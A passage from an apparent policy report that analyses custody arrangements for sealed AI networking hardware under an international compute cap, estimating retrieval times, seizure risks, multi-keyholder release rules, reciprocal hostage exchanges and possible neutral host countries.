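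On these figures, a custodian that kept three-quarters of the hardware could still prevent a state from training the very largest models in a useful time, but not many smaller ones. This protection would also weaken over time. Nesov estimates that training methods that became available in 2026 get about three times as much from the same computation, so a model at the level of Fable 5.0 would now need around 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Researchers could keep finding such methods while the hardware was in storage, and after a few years a quarter of it might be as useful as all of it was when it was stored.

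### Estimates for the three arrangements

The table below adds up the stages for the 65,536-chip example. These are original estimates, and there seem to be no published ones to compare them with. Each entry gives a low, middle and high figure in days. The figures for the international body are for a store on the depositor's territory, as in McGoldrick's proposal for Japan's plutonium. For a store abroad, the third-country transport figures would apply.

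| Stage | National custody | International custody | Third-country custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0 / 14 / 120 | 0 / 14 / 120 | 0 / 14 / 120 |
| Release decision | None | 1 / 30 / 180 | 1 / 30 / 180 |
| Opening and inventory | 1 / 3 / 10 | 1 / 3 / 10 | 1 / 3 / 10 |
| Transport | 1 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 2 / 5 | 3 / 7 / 35 |
| Installation, cabling and testing | 10 / 25 / 60 | 10 / 25 / 60 | 10 / 25 / 60 |
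| **Lawful retrieval** | **12 / 44 / 195** | **13 / 74 / 375** | **15 / 79 / 405** |
| **Forced retrieval** | **11 / 28 / 68** | **11 / 28 / 68** | **13 / 33 / 98 with the host's help** |

The low figures for a lawful request assume an emergency procedure with no notice. The high figure for notice is the four months that Finke proposes for withdrawal. The one-month figure for the decision is a guess, and the six-month figure is the time the Kazakh agreement allows a party just to choose an arbitrator. A real refusal can last indefinitely, as Venezuela found with its gold. The figures for opening assume that 20 inspectors could check 5,120 switches in about three days, at five minutes per switch, and count the transceivers by the sealed case. The forced totals leave out the notice and the decision and allow at most three days for opening the store. The high figure for foreign transport assumes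 that the hardware can't go by air.

The figures for taking the hardware back by force are fairly consistent with how quickly North Korea and Iran acted, but neither case shows how long it takes to get 5,120 machines working together.

Distance adds little to the return time. In the middle estimate for third-country custody, transport takes seven of the 79 days, five more than a domestic journey, while the decision and installation together take 55. If everyone cooperates, installation takes most of the time. In the high estimate, notice and the decision take 300 of the 405 days. For a depositor worried about a slow return, the release procedure therefore matters more than distance, provided that the host has an airport and a usable air route.

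International custody on the depositor's territory does badly by this measure. In the middle case, lawful retrieval takes 30 days longer than under national custody, but forced retrieval takes the same time. Its benefit would have to come from making the breach obvious.

Even if a forced retrieval took only 28 days, the delay would be useful to other governments. It would extend the breakout time for a 44-day run to 72 days, an increase of almost two-thirds. For a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which takes the full cluster less than five days, retrieval would account for most of the breakout time.

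Third-country custody delays a breach much longer if the host refuses to take part, but no storage arrangement can delay a breach for longer than it would take to buy replacement hardware.

A depositor would worry most that a rival could seize sealed hardware faster than the depositor could lawfully retrieve its own. Suppose the rival's hardware is stored in its own country and the depositor's is in a third country. On the middle estimates, a rival that breaks the seals starts training on day 28. If the depositor files its request on the day the seals break, its cluster is ready on day 79, a week after the rival could have finished a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

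Most of that gap comes from procedure. If there were no notice period and the decision took one day, the depositor would have its cluster working on day 36, eight days behind the rival. It would be further behind if it learned of the breach late or if the host wanted proof before releasing the hardware. An emergency release clause would therefore help the depositor much more than a nearer warehouse. But it would also be the easiest way to get hardware out on a false accusation, so the parties would have to agree in advance on what evidence was enough, such as an alarm from a remote seal that inspectors had not been allowed to investigate within a day.

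## Who could seize the hardware, and can divided custody prevent it?

The depositor is the party most likely to seize stored hardware, because it already has the chips that the hardware connects and engineers who know how to install it. A host state, a rival or a member of an international body would more often gain by keeping the hardware from the depositor. Depositors fear being wrongly refused their hardware at least as much as other governments fear that it will be removed early.

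### Seizure under the three arrangements

For international custody, the table covers only a store on the depositor's territory. A store abroad would also face the risks listed for third-country custody.

| Who might seize it | Custody | Motive | Obstacle | Warning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depositor | National | To break the cap or answer a rival's breach | Seals and inspectors | Hours to days, if seals report remotely | Other states open their own stores |
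| Depositor | International | Same | A second key, but the depositor's own guards | Same | Same, with a clearer case for sanctions |
| Depositor | Third-country | Same | Foreign guards and a border | Perhaps none, if the host helps | Same, plus penalties for the host |
| Host state | National or international | The host is the depositor | See above | See above | See above |
| Host state | Third-country | Pressure from an ally, sanctions, unpaid debts | Treaty promises, immunities, reputation | Often none before the first refusal | Tribunal, retaliation, replacements |
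| Powerful member of the body | National | Little, since it has no vote on release | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Powerful member of the body | International | To keep a rival's hardware locked up | Fixed criteria and voting rules | Stalled decisions | Emergency release, or breaking the lock |
| Powerful member of the body | Third-country | Same | The host's independence | Little, since pressure can be private | Dividing the hardware among hosts |
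| Rival using force | National or international | To stop the depositor using the hardware | The depositor's armed forces | Military preparations | Retaliation |
| Rival using force | Third-country | Same, at less risk of a wider war | Usually weaker defences | Perhaps only hours | Other sites, security guarantees |
| Thieves | National or international | Resale | The depositor's guards | A remote alarm or the next inspection | Police, blocked serial numbers |
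| Thieves | Third-country | Resale | The host's guards and customs | Same | Compensation from the host |

If a depositor removed hardware from a store in its own country, inspectors would probably notice. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well inspection had worked under three kinds of nuclear treaty. The strongest widely used system of each kind had no known major failure, and these systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker predecessors repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites. The sample is small and excludes any violation that was never discovered. Still, it suggests that a government would find it harder to empty a declared store unnoticed than to keep some switches out of it in the first place.

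A depositor whose hardware is held abroad can take it back only by force or with the host's help, and the host's help is the more realistic danger. The equipment for a cluster of 65,536 chips fits on two or three cargo aircraft, so a friendly host could let it leave within days and claim that the shipment was authorised.

A host's refusal to return hardware would come with much less warning. Nothing visible changes in a store when a government decides to keep the contents, so the depositor may find out only when it asks for them back, as Venezuela did with its gold. A depositor could test its host by withdrawing a few crates every year, but a host that honours small requests might still refuse a more important one.

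A powerful member of an international body may be able to stop others from removing the hardware, even though it can't remove it itself. A member that had secretly kept a second network would gain the most from doing this. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger for chips that lock down unless all the major states sign regular updates to their built-in rules. A state that had found a way round the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign the updates for everyone else's. If the store is on the depositor's territory, the depositor can respond to a wrongful veto by breaking the lock, but then it looks like the violator.

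A rival that used force would probably bomb the store, since destroying switches is easier than carrying away 250 tonnes of equipment. It would almost certainly know where the store was, because inspected stores can't be secret. *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009) made this point about warheads stored under international supervision. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar exposure when they agreed to tell each other where their nuclear bases were. But each side could have answered an attack on those bases with the rest of its arsenal, whereas a small host state has no such protection.

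Thieves would find the transceivers attractive. A thousand of them would be worth $1.1 million at the $1,100 each that *ACOS* lists, and would weigh only 150 kilograms, assuming 150 grams each. Ordinary theft would matter little to an AI agreement, but a government could use it as an excuse. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could let some of its chips "go missing" and send them to a secret data centre. They note that this is plausible only if chips sometimes really do go missing. An agreement could remove the excuse by counting every lost item against the hardware the depositor may keep in use.

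### How many keyholders should agree?

Dividing the power to release hardware among several keyholders makes it harder for any one of them to release it improperly, but it can also make it easier for one of them to block a proper request.

Suppose three keyholders each have a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request, independently of one another. If all three must approve, a legitimate request succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time and fails 27.1% of the time. If two approvals are enough, it fails only if at least two keyholders refuse. Exactly two refuse 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% of the time, and all three refuse 0.1% of the time, so it fails 2.8% of the time.

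The calculation for improper requests is similar. If each keyholder has a 10% chance of approving one, all three approve it 0.1% of the time and at least two approve it 2.8% of the time. The table applies the same error rates to some other rules.

| Release rule | Legitimate requests blocked | Improper requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder decides | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 19% | 1% |
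| All of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring all three keyholders rather than two raises the rate of wrongful refusals by 24.3 percentage points and lowers the rate of improper releases by 2.7 points. If legitimate and improper requests are equally common, requiring the third key is worthwhile only if an improper release does more than nine times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If nine requests in ten are legitimate, an improper release must do more than 81 times as much harm. Most requests would probably be for a few spare parts, where an improper release does little damage. Improperly releasing the equipment for a whole cluster could be far more harmful, so an agreement might require two keys for spares and all three for a cluster.

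These figures hold only if the keyholders make their mistakes independently, which allies would not do. Suppose two of the three always vote together. Under the two-of-three rule, they decide every case, and both error rates rise from 2.8% to 10%. Under the all-of-three rule, there are in effect only two votes, so the rates are 19% and 1%. Keyholders without a formal alliance could also make the same mistake if they relied on the same intelligence report or faced the same threat.

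Average error rates can also be misleading. A keyholder that approved routine requests for years might have a low average error rate and still refuse during a confrontation with the depositor, when the depositor most needed the hardware. If a crisis made two allied keyholders 80% likely to refuse together, the two-of-three rule would block 80% of legitimate requests, however fair the third keyholder was.

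Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar problem with the rules built into AI chips. If three major states or blocs decided those rules by majority vote, two could collude and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. For a hardware store, that would mean something close to the all-of-three rule, with its many wrongful refusals. They suggest softening the veto by letting a majority extend the existing rules when the parties can't agree on new ones. A store could similarly let a majority continue routine releases of spares while a larger release was in dispute.

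Having several keyholders might also make it less useful to threaten any one of them. Schelling (1980), an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, lists requiring several signatures on a cheque as one way to delegate a decision. He argues separately that a negotiator who plainly cannot make a concession is often in a stronger position. A host that could not lawfully open the store alone could more credibly refuse a great power's demands, although everyone would know that its police could still force the door.

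### Splitting the parts or the sites

Another way to divide custody is to separate things that work only together. Schelling gives the examples of partners who tear a treasure map in half, or have one carry the gun and the other the ammunition. A depositor could store its switches in one country and its transceivers in another, so that neither host could supply a working network alone.

This would work only if the depositor couldn't buy the missing half. At the prices in *ACOS*, the 65,536-chip network's 5,120 switches would cost about $154 million and its 393,216 transceivers about $433 million. A government determined to break the agreement could afford either, so the agreement would have to control sales of both.

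Splitting the parts also creates more ways to lose the use of them. Schelling called storing nuclear warheads apart from their missiles a perverse kind of dispersal, because an enemy could then disable the weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the route between them. A depositor with parts in two countries would likewise need both sites to survive and both hosts to cooperate. If each host had an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the depositor would have a 19% chance of being unable to use the hardware.

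Dividing the gear into complete smaller sets has the opposite effect, protecting the depositor rather than everyone else. Suppose each of four hosts holds everything needed for a quarter of the cluster. With the same 10% error rates, there is a 34% chance that at least one host wrongly refuses, but only a 0.01% chance that all four do, so the depositor almost always gets something back. But there is also a 34% chance that at least one host approves an improper request, and a quarter of the cluster could complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 18 days.

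Dividing the network parts among three hosts could enforce a two-of-three rule. One host would keep switches and transceivers, another transceivers and network cards, and the third network cards and switches. Any two hosts could supply a complete network, but no single host could. Nobody seems to have proposed this for AI hardware. It would require two full sets of these parts, and the extra switches and transceivers alone would cost about $590 million, more than a third of the price of the chips. Crews would also have to refit a network card for every chip, which would lengthen even a lawful retrieval.

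### Holding each other's hardware

The United States and China could store each other's networking gear. This would revive the exchange of hostages, which Schelling thought worth studying for situations where the parties don't trust each other and no court can enforce their promises. Economists have applied the idea to contracts, as Williamson (1983) did in *Credible Commitments*, which analysed reciprocal acts that protect a relationship when the partners have made irreversible, specialised investments.

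A good hostage is valuable to the giver but nearly worthless to the holder. Parisi (2017) illustrates this with Williamson's story of the ugly princess, in which a besieged king who must hand over a daughter chooses the uglier one because her captors are less likely to run off with her. A pledge that both sides value equally is ordinary collateral. Parisi adds that the holder of an attractive pledge may look for a way to trigger the condition that lets him keep it.

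Fast switches that work with anyone's chips would therefore be poor hostages. If China held such switches for the United States, it could accuse Washington of a violation, keep them and install them in its own data centres. They would already be on Chinese soil under Chinese guard, so China could use them almost as quickly as switches under national custody once it had adapted them to its own chips and software. The United States could do the same with China's hardware.

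Equipment that works only with its owner's chips would be safer to exchange. NVIDIA and Huawei both make networking equipment designed around their own processors. A depositor could also erase a switch's built-in software before handing it over and keep the cryptographic keys needed to reload it. The holder would then gain much less by keeping the switch, but could still take it apart to copy the design or hide something in it before returning it.

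The hardware must also be hard for the giver to replace. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshall's son William as a guarantee that John would keep a bargain. John used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to do it. A state that can make new switches is in much the same position as John. Its rival would be far more willing to destroy equipment than Stephen was to kill a child, so the threat would be more believable, but it would also matter less.

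Another drawback Schelling saw is that neither side can be sure how much the other values what it has given up. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he values her. Similarly, a government might hand over switches it was about to retire, or keep a second set hidden.

An online summary of Williamson's article rejects the whole approach on the ground that the holder will do whatever benefits it at the time. This is a serious problem if all the hardware is returned at once, because a side that has returned its rival's hardware has nothing left to bargain with. Schelling's discussion of trust suggests dividing one large exchange into many small ones, so that a party that cheats in any round loses more in future exchanges than it gains. The two governments could return their 5,120 switches in 54 batches of up to 96. One batch connects 2,048 chips, which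 would take almost four years to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At one batch a day, the exchange would take under eight weeks, which is acceptable for an orderly end to the agreement but too slow for an emergency.

A milder form of reciprocal custody would leave the hardware at home. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two rival blocs could build the secure enclosures around the other's chips, since each would want a design the other couldn't bypass. For stored hardware, Chinese engineers would design the locks and alarms on the American warehouse, and American engineers those on the Chinese one. Neither side could keep or copy the other's switches, because each would hold only its own. But a government could still cut through its own warehouse wall, so the arrangement would improve warning of a seizure much more than it would strengthen the physical barrier.

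### The race to reassemble

Some nuclear strategists think that separating weapons from their parts makes a crisis more dangerous. Schelling argued that in a world without nuclear weapons, the former nuclear powers would keep plans to rebuild them at short notice. In any serious crisis, each would have to assume that the others were starting to rebuild. The first to get a few weapons could threaten its rivals or attack their factories. Schelling had similar doubts about "strategic escrow", the idea of storing warheads far from their missiles under international supervision.

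Ford, a former American arms-control official, reports in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010) that critics often compare a race to rebuild nuclear weapons with 1914, when Germany believed it had to strike before Russia finished mobilising. A false alarm at one AI store could set off a similar race.

The oldest answer to the threat of seizure is that other countries' ability to respond will deter it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 proposed distributing nuclear plants and stockpiles so that no country had a marked advantage. Seizing a plant would have been "a clear signal of warlike intent", and other countries would have had their own plants with which to respond. The writer Jonathan Schell later extended the argument to a world in which countries had no nuclear weapons, only the knowledge and factories to make them. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz objected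 that only finished weapons, not factories, can deter anyone.

Ford finds two other replies unconvincing. Michael Mazarr, who edited a book on storing nuclear arsenals in pieces, thought it highly unlikely that states would plan to launch weapons as soon as they reassembled them. Ford answers that a state ahead in reassembly might well be tempted to launch unless its rival's unfinished weapons were safe from attack. Bruce Blair, who cautiously favoured central depots for warheads, argued that the first rearmed forces would steady the rest of the crisis. Ford calls this an astonishing concession because it implies that ready weapons are more stable than separated ones.

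The objection is weaker for AI because the first few switches give a government very little. Even a full cluster of 65,536 chips needs 44 days for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so other governments would have some time to respond. *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009), a reply to Schelling, traces the argument to the seemingly limitless power of nuclear weapons, which is supposed to make them irresistible in a major crisis. A lead of a few days in AI would be irresistible only to a government that expected the resulting model to be about as decisive as nuclear weapons. Some people expect this of superintelligence, and a government that agreed with them might race just as hard.

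The objection is stronger for AI in another respect. Waltz worried that an aggressor might seize a city such as Hamburg before its opponents had rebuilt their weapons, then count on their reluctance to start a nuclear war to get it back. Similarly, a government that broke a compute cap could finish its training run, copy the model, and keep the copy after putting the switches back under seal.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rival blocs would stay in an agreement. They find that even a 10% perceived risk of catastrophe from an uncontrolled race could be enough to keep them in, if winning is worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power and the first to defect has at most a 75% chance of winning. Custody could change that chance, and a cruder version of the model shows how much it matters. If the existing balance is worth 1, and losing the race and a catastrophe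 are both worth 0, then defecting first is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01. This is so close to break-even that staying would be better if the blocs considered a catastrophe even slightly worse than losing. Defecting would be worth 1.22 if the first to defect had a 90% chance of winning, but only 0.81 if the chance were 60%.

Custody terms affect that chance of winning because they determine how soon the other side can respond. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement either side can leave quickly may be more stable than one that binds both tightly, because a victim can answer a breach at once. This would not hold if a few hours of cheating brought a decisive advantage, but they considered that implausible in 2025. Storing one side's hardware at home and the other's abroad is therefore especially risky, because lawfully retrieving hardware from abroad would take much longer than seizing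 it at home.

Some of Schelling's suggestions for nuclear crises would also suit a store of sealed AI hardware. He thought that rivals in a rearmament race might just manage to agree on small, equal arsenals under the inspections already in place. The AI equivalent would let each side release as much hardware as the other had removed, with inspectors watching both. Schelling also saw value in making preparations so visible that each side could tell when the other was not making any. Remotely monitored seals could do this for a warehouse. He wanted planners to simulate the logistics before anyone adopted a new arrangement. The United States and China could go further and run a real test, with each retrieving and installing the hardware for one small cluster under supervision.

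Leaving each side with some fast hardware might also help, though it would require a higher cap. Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist whom Ford discusses, thought that a small hidden stock of weapons would matter less if the other side still had a substantial arsenal. Similarly, a secret cluster of 2,048 chips would be a bigger threat to an agreement that had put nearly all fast hardware in storage than to one that let everyone keep clusters several times that size.

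### A host for American and Chinese hardware

Schelling observes that two people who don't trust each other may find a third whom they both trust, and let that person hold the stakes. The United States and China would have trouble finding a country to fill that role. The country should have no military alliance with either and not depend too heavily on either for trade or weapons. It would also need a usable air route to both, guards who could stop a small raid, and laws that exempted the store from later sanctions.

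Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese data-centre operators in five countries, which are natural first candidates for custody. Norway belongs to NATO, so China would probably reject it. Saudi Arabia buys many of its weapons from the United States and is in a region where attackers have already hit data centres. Chile has free-trade agreements with both the United States and China but belongs to the Rio Treaty, a defence pact that includes the United States. The United States named Kenya a major non-NATO ally in 2024. Namibia has no comparable tie to either side. Chile, Kenya and Namibia have not had to guard anything that a great power badly wanted.

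Switzerland has much more experience as an intermediary, but it froze Russian assets in 2022, and China would have to assume that the Swiss might join Western sanctions again. EU members almost surround Switzerland, so they could also close the air route. Singapore has free-trade agreements with both countries and excellent transport links. However, American warships and patrol aircraft regularly operate from there, and the island is small and close to waters where the two countries might fight. Brazil is large, coastal and far from any likely battlefield, though it belongs to the Rio Treaty too. China is its biggest export market and American sanctions could hurt its banks, so both countries could put pressure on it.

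Each side could deposit its hardware with a host friendlier to its rival. Such a host would be unlikely to help the depositor remove the hardware early, but the depositor would have good reason to fear never getting it back. A host friendlier to the depositor would be more likely to return the hardware, but also more likely to help remove it early.

Storing both sides' hardware in the same building would avoid some of these problems. The host could not quietly return one side's crates while the other side's inspectors were on the site, and a rule requiring equal releases to both sides would be easy to apply. If either side bombed the building, it would destroy its own hardware too, which should discourage an attack unless the attacker had a hidden second set. Using two such buildings in different regions, perhaps in Brazil and Singapore, would limit the damage from a local war or a change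 in one host's policy.

The host would still be much weaker than either depositor, so the arrangement would depend on both preferring a neutral store to the chance of coercing the host. That preference might not last through a war over Taiwan. Neither government seems to have named a country it would accept as host.
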